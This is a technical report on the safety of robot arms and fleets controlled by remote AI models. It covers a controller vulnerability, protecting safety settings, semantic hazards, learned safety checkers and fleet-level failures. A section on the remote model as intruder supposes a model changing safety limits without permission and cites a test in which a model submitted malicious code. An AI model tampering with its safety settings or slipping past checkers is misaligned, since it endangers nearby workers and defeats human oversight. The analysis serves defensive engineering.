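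An arm that takes commands from a remote model needs a network connection, but it doesn't have to accept inbound connections. The company's manual prohibits inbound connections from neighboring networks and limits outgoing ones to what the job requires. The example arm could meet both conditions if a small computer beside it opened the connection to the cloud. That computer would still have to send commands to the arm, so an intruder who controlled the computer could reach any service left open on the arm.

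Universal Robots does not say whether the flaw reaches the safety controller. Its advisory describes code running on the main computer's operating system. The severity entries in CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) list no effect on connected systems, but the scorers may have counted the whole control box as one system. An intruder could immediately command any motion, though the limits already loaded on the safety board should still apply. The greater concern is that the main computer also stores the settings files, so the board might load an altered file at the next restart. IOActive's demonstration used much older software, and the current safety board may reject an altered file. Until Universal Robots shows that it does, an assessor should assume that an intruder could use the flaw to change the safety settings.

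Sources disagree about whether anyone has used the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026) says attacks are confirmed but gives no victim, date or source. In May, CISA knew of no attacks. On October 30, *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* (2026), a page from the threat-tracking service OffSeq, listed no reported attacks, no public attack code and no attack traffic on OffSeq's sensors. The claim of confirmed attacks is probably wrong, though few factories watch their robot networks closely enough to notice an attack.

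Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026), dated March 24, describes a second problem, which the company found in its own testing. In software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, some network services keep running when the settings screen shows them as disabled. This matters more for remotely driven arms than the notice's description suggests. The robot's firewall still works and its ports are closed on delivery, so the services are reachable only if someone opens a port by hand. Some of these services also accept remote commands while a person is controlling the arm with the handheld pendant.

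The company calls an accident unlikely because it would require someone to open a port, an outside party to connect and move the arm, and an operator to be within reach at the time. There were no reports from customers. With a remote model, however, an outside party is connected all day, and the integrator may have opened a port for it on purpose. A technician who steps in with the pendant could then be standing beside an arm that still follows the model.

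Customers who cannot update are told to disable the Dashboard Server on the settings screen, but according to the notice, that screen may show the wrong status for a service on the affected versions. The notice doesn't list which services are affected, so it is safer to block the Dashboard Server's port with a separate firewall until the update is installed.

### When the remote model is the intruder

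The remote model itself may try to change the safety settings without permission. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described how a model under test had submitted malicious code to a real software project. A model that controls a robot arm already has a connection to the site, so it may need only one security flaw to change settings as well as send motions.

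AI models can also make attacks cheaper for people. In *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, Kovacs (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another model from the same maker. People directed the work, which left the device unusable. Even so, an operator should not count on using different controller models to keep an attack from spreading.

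The safety controller also takes some information from programs by design. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* shows that a program on the arm can declare the mass of the payload, and that the safety system rejects values outside the allowed range. A false value within the range would still pass. Suppose the example arm has a momentum limit of 20 kg m/s and carries its 5 kg box. If a program declares the gripper empty, and the momentum calculation relies on that value, the controller counts 20 kg of moving mass instead of 25 kg and allows 1.0 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s. The password and checksum don't prevent this, because no setting has changed. The integrator can guard against it by setting the tool speed limit for the heaviest load, because the controller can check speed without knowing the mass.

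### A procedure for protecting the settings

The measures below work best together, since each leaves a gap that another can cover.

1. **Put the safety controller and its settings on separate hardware, off the shared network.** This stops an intruder on the main computer from editing the limits directly. Texas Instruments (2022), which makes chips for robots, describes separate safety chips as the traditional design. It also describes a cheaper one that puts both safety channels inside the main computing and communication processors. An assessor of that design needs evidence that a fault or intruder in the ordinary software cannot cross over.

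2. **Require a physical switch for changes.** This stops anyone who is not at the robot, even someone with every password. The switch has to cut the connection that carries the changes, which the refinery's key did not do. If the safety board loads its limits from the main computer at every start, an installer cannot simply cut that link. The maker would have to store the limits on the board.

3. **Sign the settings.** An engineer signs each settings file with a secret key kept away from the robots, and the safety controller accepts only files with a valid signature. This stops the forgery that defeated the checksum. The signature should also cover the arm's serial number and a version number. Otherwise an intruder could reinstall an old signed file with looser limits, or one meant for another arm.

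4. **Keep safety settings out of over-the-air updates.** The channel that delivers new models and software should be unable to carry limits or zones. Someone who steals an update account then can't change the limits on all 10,000 arms in one night.

5. **Keep an independent record of the configuration.** This exposes a change that the robot's own screen does not show. ABB's manuals for its SafeMove safety controller describe a suitable record, a safety report from ABB that lists every parameter, shows the zones on a floor plan and includes the checksum. The person who validates each function signs it, and a technician then locks the configuration. The record belongs on a system that neither the robots nor the model's operator can write to.

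6. **Check the settings after each restart, before the arm has power.** This catches a changed file at the moment it takes effect. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* describes an add-on that lets external hardware monitor the checksum, so the hardware could keep the arm off until the code matches the record.

The record must include the settings of the sensors around the arm. A reply in *Get safety configuration unique identifier via script*, another thread on the Universal Robots forum, says that the checksum covers only the robot's own settings. Someone could therefore shrink a scanner's protective field from 2.1 m to 1 m without changing the arm's checksum. MiR, a Danish maker of mobile robots, publishes checksums for both its scanners and its safety controller so that customers can compare them.

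An intruder on the main computer could also send the old checksum to an automatic check, and according to the forum thread on the checksum, reading the stored value is not safety-rated. Technicians should therefore run the over-limit test from the previous section on some of the arms. If someone has tampered with 1% of the fleet, testing 300 arms at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered arm. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. The tampering may be confined to one warehouse, so the operator should draw a separate sample at each site.

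False alarms can make the check after a restart ineffective. Ayers's help page *Troubleshooting C203A0 Safety Settings Mismatch Fault* covers Beacon, an add-on for Universal Robots arms. It says a safety settings mismatch is expected after someone installs or updates the add-on, and tells users to clear the fault by accepting the new settings. A worker who does this after every update will probably do the same after an attack. Before accepting new settings, the engineer should compare them with the record, and update the record if the new values are right.

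Operators also need to install security fixes, and banning all remote updates would delay them. Universal Robots' *Secure setup of UR cobots* describes updating by taking a USB drive to each arm. Remote updates of the ordinary software are a reasonable compromise if the settings are checked after each one. USB drives carry their own risk, because the arms can automatically run scripts from them with unrestricted privileges. The company advises turning this feature off when it is not in use.

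### What standards and law require

Two sets of standards and two European laws cover parts of this procedure.

| Rule | What it requires for safety settings | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Cybersecurity measures as far as they affect robot safety | In force as a voluntary standard since February 2025 |
| IEC 62443 | Separate network zones, controlled links between them, and protection matched to the likely attacker | Voluntary standard |
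| EU Machinery Regulation | Protection of safety software and settings against corruption, and a record of changes | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Protection of settings against unauthorized change, security updates, and reports of exploited flaws | Reporting since September 11, 2026, the rest from December 11, 2027 |

Under IEC 62443, a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems, designers group equipment into zones and control the links between them. Universal Robots' manual calls these "trust zones and conduits" when it tells integrators to carry out a threat assessment. The IEC 62443 part on risk assessment requires safety equipment to be in its own zone. If that is impossible, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. This separation is hard in an arm whose main computer stores the safety limits, so an assessor may have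 to treat that computer, and anything that can freely reach it, as part of the safety system.

The same standards define four security levels. Level 1 covers accidental misuse, level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means, and levels 3 and 4 cover skilled attackers with moderate and extensive resources. For the example fleet, level 2 would be hard to justify, because a capable model may be connected to every arm and an attack that worked on one arm would work on all of them.

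The Machinery Regulation requires the maker of a machine to ensure that its control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. It is debatable whether this covers a model that the operator chose to connect. Another clause applies whether or not there is malice, and requires that connecting a remote device not lead to a hazardous situation. A server in a data center would seem to count as a remote device. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its safety software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. An operator could use that evidence to find out when an arm's limit changed, provided an intruder could not erase it.

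Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours. This reporting duty already applies to products sold before the law took effect, including the arms in an existing fleet. The duties to design products securely and supply security updates will apply only to products placed on the market from December 2027.

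Mattalian (2026), in *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms*, reports that Universal Robots is building security and compliance features into its seventh generation of arms and PolyScope X. Most arms already in use fall outside the new design rules, and the protection of their settings depends on what the integrator and operator do on site.

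## Harm a robot can do without breaking any limit

Even if nobody tampers with the safety settings, a robot can hurt people while staying within every limit. Suppose an arm like the example arm works in the kitchen of a care home and never exceeds 0.1 m/s. Its kinetic energy is at most 0.125 joules, 1% of the warehouse maximum. It could still hand a resident someone else's medicine, pour boiling water beside a visiting child, or put a plastic tray on a lit stove. It could also pour bleach and then ammonia into the same bucket, which produces toxic gas, or stop where it blocks a fire exit.

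Stopping the arm would not help in that last case, because it is already still, which is usually its safe state. Stopping could also make the harm from the boiling water worse if it left the kettle tilted.

In all these cases, the limits apply to geometry and force, but the harm depends on what the objects are and what people need. The measured state in Or's notation includes joint angles, speeds and perhaps the positions of people, but not the contents of a bottle or a resident's allergies. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls such hazards semantic and adds that the harm often comes well after the act. A resident may fall ill hours after taking the wrong pill, and no sensor on the arm would register the illness.

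### The same motion with a different object

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) distinguish between paired safe and harmful tasks that need the same motion, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They trained four VLAs on safe tasks only. In simulation, the models completed more of the harmful tasks as they got better at the safe ones.

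One of the models, π0, then controlled a real Franka Panda arm for 100 attempts at each instruction. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the harmful ones. When handing objects to a soft mannequin representing a baby, it completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones. A low rate of harm from a clumsy model is therefore little reassurance, because a better model may complete harmful tasks more often.

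Adding refusal examples to the training data cut harmful completions on the real arm to 0.4%, or 2 in 500 attempts, without reducing success on the safe tasks. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on pairs of safe and harmful instructions that looked alike. This training is well worth doing, but it changes only the model, so its effect is lost if someone replaces the model.

### Action, decision and human-centered safety

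Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, divide robot safety into three parts:

- **Action safety** means that the robot's motion stays within physical constraints, such as joint limits, clearances and contact forces.
- **Decision safety** means that the action makes sense in its context. Putting a soft toy on a hot stove fails this test however gently the robot does it.
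- **Human-centered safety** means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. An arm that reverses suddenly may startle a worker on a ladder without coming near them.

The onboard layers described so far mostly provide action safety.

| Onboard layer | Action safety | Decision safety | Human-centered safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone, speed and joint limits | Yes, for the arm's own motion | Only if a zone keeps the arm away from the hazard | Slow motion is easier to follow |
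| Speed and separation monitoring | Yes, for people the sensors detect | No | Some, though sudden stops may surprise people |
| Power and force limiting | Yes, for blunt contact but not sharp tools | No | No |
| Command filter | Yes, for the hazards in its model | No, unless a rule names the object | Gradual slowing is less startling than a stop |

Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can cover all three parts. If safety is built only into the model, nothing blocks an unsafe action when the model is wrong. A physical filter cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous, and a judge that evaluates plans cannot guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions while carrying them out. Methods that learn people's preferences make robots easier to work with but don't enforce anything.

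They therefore propose guardrail modules that share no parameters or training objectives with the model. Every plan and command must pass through them. A decision gate checks each plan before the robot starts and can reject it or ask a person to clarify the request. An action gate checks each movement, like the command filters described earlier. Engineers can test and update one module without retraining the others.

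In one hypothetical example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In the proposed design, a monitor instead raises the action gate's minimum clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the robot slows and puts the pan down farther away. Expressing the hazard as a distance gives the physical layer a limit it can enforce, but something still has to recognize that the pan is hot.

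### Filters that take rules in words

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a command filter that accepts a written rule such as "avoid the milk box". For each proposed action, a learned component estimates the smallest margin by which the robot would avoid breaking the rule if it did its best to stay safe afterwards. If that margin is too small, the filter samples other actions and, from those that pass, picks the one closest to the proposal. An integrator could change the rule by typing a different sentence, whereas earlier filters of this type needed new training for each rule.

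The filter often makes the robot follow instructions. In a simulated block-stacking task, a simple controller alone always reached for the wrong block. With the filter, working from camera images, the robot picked up the blocks in the stated order in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four. The filter was less effective at avoiding objects. In a grabbing task, collisions fell from 76% to 46%, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and success fell from 62% to 6%.

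To check that the filter did not make the arm avoid every object, the team steered the arm toward a forbidden object in some runs and an unmentioned object in others. In the grabbing task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the unmentioned one in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

These rules are still about geometry. The sentence selects which object to avoid or approach, and training measured violations by distance. The filter does not represent the fact that bleach and ammonia must stay apart.

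The same team tested whether vision-language models could recognize failures that can't be detected by measuring distance. They showed eleven models 250 scenes in which the robot had broken a stated rule and 250 in which it had not. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy, catching 56.4% of the failures and correctly clearing 95.2% of the harmless scenes. Five models caught fewer than 10% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% but raised a false alarm in 64.4% of the harmless scenes. The failures were visible events, such as a named object tipping over or spilling, and spotting the wrong medicine is probably harder.

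*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newer model detects spills and slips from video and scores higher than ER 1.6 on safety tests. The newer model would therefore probably catch more of these failures than ER 1.6 did.

Chen and colleagues put a vision-language judge in front of a robot policy. The judge checked the task at the start and about every 20 steps, and the system held the arm still if the judge flagged a hazard. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 77% of hazards on average, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet or ring. It also stopped 10% of safe tasks on average, and 33% in the fire category. *HomeGuard* (2026) pairs each dangerous scene in its training data with a harmless version to try to prevent such false alarms.

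### What benchmarks show about physical common sense

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks refusing an openly malicious instruction at the lowest of three difficulty levels, below predicting hazards and recognizing traps in ordinary-sounding requests.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios based on injury reports from US hospitals. It also gives models a particular robot's limits, such as its maximum payload, and asks them to point to objects the robot could handle. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the picture the same and changes only the instruction. For example, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and moving it to a windowsill beside curtains is not. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gives models a complete written description of a home,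 with 96 objects and 12 hazards on average, so that mistakes in vision cannot affect the result.

| Test | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | Jindal and colleagues | Three leading models averaged 92.3% |
| Respect the robot's stated limits when choosing objects in a picture | Jindal and colleagues | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |
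| Flag an instruction that is dangerous in the pictured scene | Lu and colleagues | Thirteen models flagged 30.1% of dangerous instructions and approved 88.1% of safe ones, on average |
| Judge one action from a written description | Farag and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of unsafe actions but rejected 22.7% of safe ones |
| Plan a whole household task | Farag and colleagues | The best model produced a safe and successful plan in 78.2% of cases |

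The models recognized dangers well in text but did worse when they had to see them or plan around them, and a robot has to do both. Lu and colleagues' models judged both instructions in a pair correctly only 24.1% of the time. In Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe plans, 62% of the failures were hazards it left behind, such as an appliance still switched on. A checker that monitors only the robot's motion would miss these hazards.

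Developers have since replaced many of the tested models, so current models would probably score better. But in Jindal and colleagues' tests, smaller and faster models generally scored lower than large ones, and a checker that runs on the robot would probably have to be small.

### Can a learned checker be independent?

A checker that interprets meaning is also a learned model, so it may make the same mistakes as the remote model. For example, the language-conditioned filter processes its camera images through part of π0.5. If π0.5 also controlled the arm, both it and the filter might mistake a bottle of bleach for a bottle of water.

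A checker bought from a different company may still make many of the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate models had more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These were text tasks, so the figures may not apply directly to robots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, recommends measuring the correlation and repeating the measurement after every model update.

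The checker stops fewer harmful acts if its errors are correlated with the remote model's. Suppose the remote model chooses a harmful act in 1 of every 1,000 jobs, and the checker misses 20% of harmful acts overall. If their errors are independent, one harmful act gets through in every 5,000 jobs. If the checker misses 80% of the harmful acts that the remote model chooses, one gets through in every 1,250 jobs.

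The main reply to the objection is that even the worse figure is an improvement on 1 in 1,000. Two imperfect checks are still better than one, especially if engineers build them differently. *SafeDSE* (2026) lists this arrangement in a catalog of safety designs, because a checker with a different implementation should not repeat a systematic fault in the component it checks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes experiments in which pairing different programs made a failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average. The benefit depended on how often both programs failed together.

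When several models check a robot's actions, letting any one of them veto an action can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each additional model with a veto also causes more false stops.

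False stops could outnumber real ones. If an arm does 1,000 jobs a day and one is harmful, a judge with a 10% false alarm rate would stop about 100 safe jobs a day. Staff who see that many needless stops will probably start approving the stopped jobs without looking. The false alarm rate may be lower in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues made their safe tasks resemble harmful ones.

Repeated attempts get past such a judge even faster than they get past the statistical filters described earlier. If the judge has an independent 23% chance of missing each harmful request, it has a 93% chance of missing at least one of ten different requests.

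An assessor cannot verify a learned checker the way they can verify a speed limit. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 hazards, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 hazards without a miss, and the result would apply only to hazards like those in the test. The integrator should therefore let the checker add restrictions but never loosen a certified limit. When the checker flags a hazard, the arm should respond in a way that suits the task, such as setting a kettle upright before stopping.

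### Rules that don't depend on understanding

A check with no learned parts is the most independent. Farag and colleagues define each of their 41 hazards as a combination of an action, a kind of object and a property, such as wiping a stove burner while it is hot. Ordinary code can apply such a rule, and an engineer can read and test it, but the robot needs reliable information about the object. Barcodes, scales, locks and switches can supply this without a vision model.

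A list of forbidden objects is the simplest rule. An onboard scanner could reject any item whose barcode is missing or on the list. The arm could also compare the item's weight with the product record, which would catch some wrong labels. For medicine, the scanner could check the package against the resident's prescription, so the model never chooses the drug.

Such lists will always be incomplete because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, nobody can write down every harmful combination. Thirty cleaning products make 435 pairs. A locked cabinet removes the need to list the pairs if it releases one product at a time and no other until a person has emptied the bucket. Locks also work for knives and solvents, as long as the model cannot operate the locks through one of the arm's digital outputs. A sensor on the stove's power supply could trigger a stop if the arm comes near while the stove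 is on. Zones that the arm may not enter can keep a fire exit clear.

A task whitelist lists the tasks a robot may do, and the robot refuses everything else. Hansen and Xu describe a setup that suits this, in which developers declare the functions that the reasoning model may call. For the example arm, the list might contain only moving a box from the conveyor to one of 40 shelves. The list has to be on the robot, because an intruder who controls the server could ignore a list stored there. If a VLA carries out the task, the whitelist restricts only the request, and the VLA could still move the box somewhere else. Stored motions give a stronger guarantee, because the model chooses only which one to run and when.

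Whitelists also let a person review every permitted task. Ten tasks with 30 kinds of item make 300 combinations, which would take an assessor 25 hours at five minutes each. In a home with 96 objects, just putting one object on or in another gives 9,120 combinations, which would take 760 hours. Whether to permit many of them would also depend on who was in the room.

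## Harm across a fleet that no single robot's limits can see

If a bad model update reached all 10,000 example arms, the onboard limits would still hold each arm with working safety functions to about 1.2 m/s and 18 joules at worst. But these limits do not restrict how many arms do harm at once. They also do not prevent fleet-level hazards, in which many robots cause harm together while each stays within its own limits.

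### When every arm needs its limit at once

The cap depends on safety functions that occasionally fail. If each arm runs 8,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 80 million hours. PL d allows 0.1 to 1 dangerous failure per million hours, so 8 to 80 arms a year would lose a safety function such as the speed limit.

How much this matters depends on how soon someone finds the failure and how often the arm needs the function. A relay stuck closed may go unnoticed until it has to open, and Hauke and colleagues give one test a year as the minimum for such parts in a two-channel PL d design. If technicians test every arm once a year, a failure lasts half a year on average, so 4 to 40 arms lack a working speed limit at any moment.

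Suppose that with a well-behaved model, each arm needs its speed limit once in ten years. A fleet of 10,000 arms then needs it 1,000 times a year, spread across arms and months. If the limit has failed on 40 arms, about four of those occasions each year involve an arm that cannot respond. If someone is within reach a tenth of the time, an arm hits a person at excessive speed about once every two and a half years.

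A bad model could command excessive speed on all 10,000 arms within a minute. The 40 unprotected arms would exceed the limit, and four of them would have someone within reach. The fleet would have ten years' worth of accidents in that minute, and the other 36 arms would endanger the next person to come close.

The hardware failures are still independent, because a relay in one warehouse wears out regardless of the relays elsewhere. What breaks is the assumption that arms need their limits at different times and for unrelated reasons. One shared model can make every arm need its limit at the same moment. (A flaw in shared firmware, as in the refinery attack, would also make the failures themselves coincide.)

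The arm's ordinary controller would slow most of these commands before the safety controller had to act. An assessor should not count on this, because the ordinary controller has no stated failure rate. Every arm also runs the same software, so a bug that lets an excessive command through on one arm will probably do so on all of them.

Constant demand also wears out parts. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine safety*, gives the standard formula for a switch's mean time to dangerous failure in years:

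B/(0.1n)

Here *n* is the number of operations a year, and *B* is the number of operations after which a tenth of the switches have failed dangerously. For a contactor, a heavy relay that cuts motor power, with a *B* of 2 million, one operation a day gives an average of 54,795 years to a dangerous failure. One a minute over a 16-hour day gives 57 years. A fleet of 10,000 arms with one such contactor each would go from about one dangerous failure every five years to about 175 a year. A second channel would normally still cut the power. On Universal Robots arms, a crossed limit also leaves the arm in recovery mode until a person steps in, so a model cannot repeat the violation all day, as it could on an arm that restarts by itself.

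Some simpler safety functions have one channel and an automatic test. Hauke and colleagues explain that the test should run at least 100 times as often as the arm needs the function, unless it runs each time the function is needed and stops the machine in time. An hourly test is therefore enough if the arm needs the function about once every four days. If a model triggered the limit once a minute, the test would have to run every 0.6 seconds.

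The most direct remedy for the two-channel arm is to test it more often. Monthly tests would cut the average number of unprotected arms from 40 to about 3. An automatic test at every nightly restart would cut it to about 0.1, so on most days the whole fleet would be protected. The test has to exercise the complete function, including the relay that removes power.

### When all the robots stop

The best-documented fleet-level harm has come from robots stopping, most clearly in the case of robotaxis (driverless taxis). On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers stayed inside for nearly two hours. According to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026), some cars stood in the fast lane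 with traffic passing on both sides, and Baidu has more than 1,000 cars in the city. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles running into the stopped cars, though there were no reports of injuries.

数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article in Chinese, attributes the stop to a lost cloud connection, which triggered the cars' built-in minimum-risk response and made them stop where they were. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. If it is correct, the onboard fallback worked as intended on every car. A stationary car breaks no limit on speed or force, and the danger came from where the cars stopped and how many stopped at once.

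On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in congested streets.

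Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that the fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. The city's emergency management director complained that emergency crews had to move such cars themselves. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

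A warehouse fleet could have the same backlog. If each of the 10,000 example arms needed five minutes of a person's help every eight hours, about 104 remote staff would be busy on average. A team of 120 could answer 1,440 requests an hour. If a faulty update made all the arms ask for help at once, the last would wait about seven hours.

A cloud outage that stopped a fleet of arms bolted to the floor would mostly mean lost work, but robots that need to balance could fall. If an outage made 10,000 humanoids sit down, about ten would fall within a few minutes, at the earlier rate of one fall in 1,000 attempts.

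Safety rules written for single machines can lead many robots to stop at once. According to Lundteigen, the EU's Machinery Directive requires a machine with wireless control to stop automatically when it loses the signal. This makes sense for one machine, but if thousands of robots depend on the same server, they will all stop when it fails.

### Hazards that remain hypothetical in warehouses

The other fleet-level hazards are hypothetical for robots in buildings. But a blocked aisle in a private warehouse would seldom reach the news, so the lack of famous cases is weak evidence that these hazards don't occur.

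**Blocked aisles and exits** are the closest to a documented hazard, because robotaxis have already blocked roads. Suppose robots 0.8 m wide work in a 2.4 m aisle, and each may stop only where it leaves at least 1.2 m of the width free, counting both sides. One robot leaves 1.6 m, two side by side leave 0.8 m, and three block the aisle completely. If each robot checks its position only against the walls, it calculates 1.6 m of free width, so all three obey the rule.

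**Combined loads** can exceed a building's limits. Suppose a raised storage floor can hold 5 tonnes and a robot carrying a shelf weighs 600 kg. Each robot passes its own payload check, but nine of them together weigh 5.4 tonnes. Electrical loads also add up. If 200 arms draw 0.3 kW each on average and 1.5 kW while accelerating, the site needs about 60 kW when they accelerate at different times and 300 kW if a model starts them all together. A circuit breaker should trip before the cables overheat, but that would also stop everything else on the circuit.

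Several robots could close in on one person while each keeps the correct separation distance. Two mobile robots that enter an aisle from opposite ends and stop in time can trap whoever is between them without touching anyone. On an open floor, six robots 0.8 m wide could form a closed ring about 0.7 m from a person. The separation formula allows this distance at low speed because it accounts for the risk of being hit, but not for whether the person can get out.

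Robots at every site could be given the same wrong task. In the earlier example, one harmful act got past the onboard checker in every 5,000 jobs. If each arm does 1,000 jobs a day, the fleet does 10 million, and 2,000 harmful acts get through. A site with 100 arms would have only 20 of them, which staff might take for unrelated mistakes. If a shared product record lists bleach as detergent, robots in every warehouse could put it on the wrong shelf on the same morning.

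### Layers that can see more than one robot

Preventing these hazards requires information about the group or a local rule that accounts for it. Different parties operate the main options, some of which depend on the same cloud as the model.

| Layer | Who operates it | Does it depend on the model's cloud? | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules on each robot | Robot maker and integrator | No, if the cloud cannot change them | Stops in dangerous places, simultaneous restarts |
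| Distributed Simplex | Integrator, through software on every robot | No, but each robot must sense its neighbors | Collisions between robots |
| Site safety controller with group limits | The company that runs the site | No, if it has its own sensors and network | Blocked exits, overloads, people surrounded |
| Staged release of new models | The model's operator | Yes | Faults that appear in early use |
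| Automatic fleet halt | The fleet operator | Not if it runs elsewhere | A rise in safety stops |

Local rules can make a mass stop less dangerous. According to 数智研究社, a draft mandatory standard in China, completed in June 2026, requires a self-driving system to choose a reasonable response by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stopped state, because pausing in an active traffic lane can be dangerous. A warehouse robot could similarly store a map of places where it must not stop, such as exits and crossings, and have enough onboard ability to reach a permitted place without the cloud. The map needs the same protection as the other safety settings. After a power cut, a random delay of up to ten minutes before each arm restarts would spread out the electrical load.

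Distributed Simplex runs a separate copy of the Simplex architecture on every robot. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) proves that if every robot runs this software and the group starts in a recoverable state, the group stays safe. Each robot checks its own limits and its margin to each neighbor. If the worst possible actions by both robots could use up that margin within one control step, the robot switches to its fallback controller. It returns to the main controller only when the margin would last for several steps, which prevents rapid switching.

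A limit that involves two robots would normally require them to coordinate their movements. Splitting the limit in half avoids this. In a simplified version based on speed, suppose two robots may approach each other at no more than 0.8 m/s. Each limits its own approach to 0.4 m/s, so they need no messages. This makes the robots slower than necessary at times, because a robot approaching a stationary neighbor still keeps to 0.4 m/s. The protection also fails if one robot exceeds its half. If an altered robot approaches at 1.0 m/s, the pair closes at up to 1.4 m/s even though the other robot stays within its limit.

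The proof assumes that robots measure their neighbors' positions and speeds accurately, and it covers only limits that involve one robot or a pair. Keeping at least one side of a person open and limiting the total weight on a floor both depend on all the nearby robots together, so they require a system that monitors the whole site.

A site safety controller can enforce fleet-wide limits with permits. For the raised floor, the controller would issue eight permits, each allowing one 600 kg robot onto the floor, for a total of 4.8 tonnes. A ninth robot would have to wait until another left. The same method could allow only one robot in a narrow aisle or limit how many arms accelerate at once. The controller does not need information about the robots' tasks. If it fails, robots without a permit stay out, while those already inside may still leave.

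The controller should count robots with its own sensors, such as scanners at the aisle entrances, because a bad model might influence the positions robots report. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes using external cameras to manage zones for several mobile robots. If it were connected to the fire alarm, the controller could send every robot to a parking place and keep the exits clear.

The fleet also needs a safe state for the group as a whole. In their work on Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, fly in circles that do not intersect, giving people time to intervene. A warehouse could store a parking place for each robot and routes that do not cross. In their test with ground robots, a central planner produced the commands for the whole group. A company using this design should run the planner on site, because otherwise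 a lost connection would leave the robots with only their last stored plan.

**Staged release** means giving a new model to a few robots first. A trial with 100 arms covers 100,000 jobs a day, so a fault that causes harm once in 5,000 jobs would appear about 20 times on the first day. The trial would need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of showing at least one case of a fault that appears once in a million jobs, and staff would still have to recognize the harm.

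Which robots are in the trial matters as much as how many. Spreading the trial over many sites reveals faults that depend on shelving, lighting or stock. But if only one robot at each site runs the new model, the trial will miss faults that involve several robots running it, such as three of them blocking an aisle together. An operator should therefore try the model on a few robots at many sites, and then on every robot at one site, before releasing it widely.

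This layer protects against mistakes by the model's operator but not against an intruder who controls the server. The intruder could send all 10,000 arms commands from a different model without changing the version label. Waymo responded to the blackout partly with fleet-wide updates, and any channel that delivers such updates can spread a fault just as quickly.

**An automatic fleet halt** disconnects the model when safety stops become unusually frequent. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. An automatic rule removes the temptation to wait. At the earlier rate of one unexplained safety stop per arm per year, the fleet has just over one stop an hour. An alarm set at ten stops in an hour would go off by chance about once every 300 years if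 the stops were independent. A bad model that caused one stop per arm per day would set it off in under two minutes.

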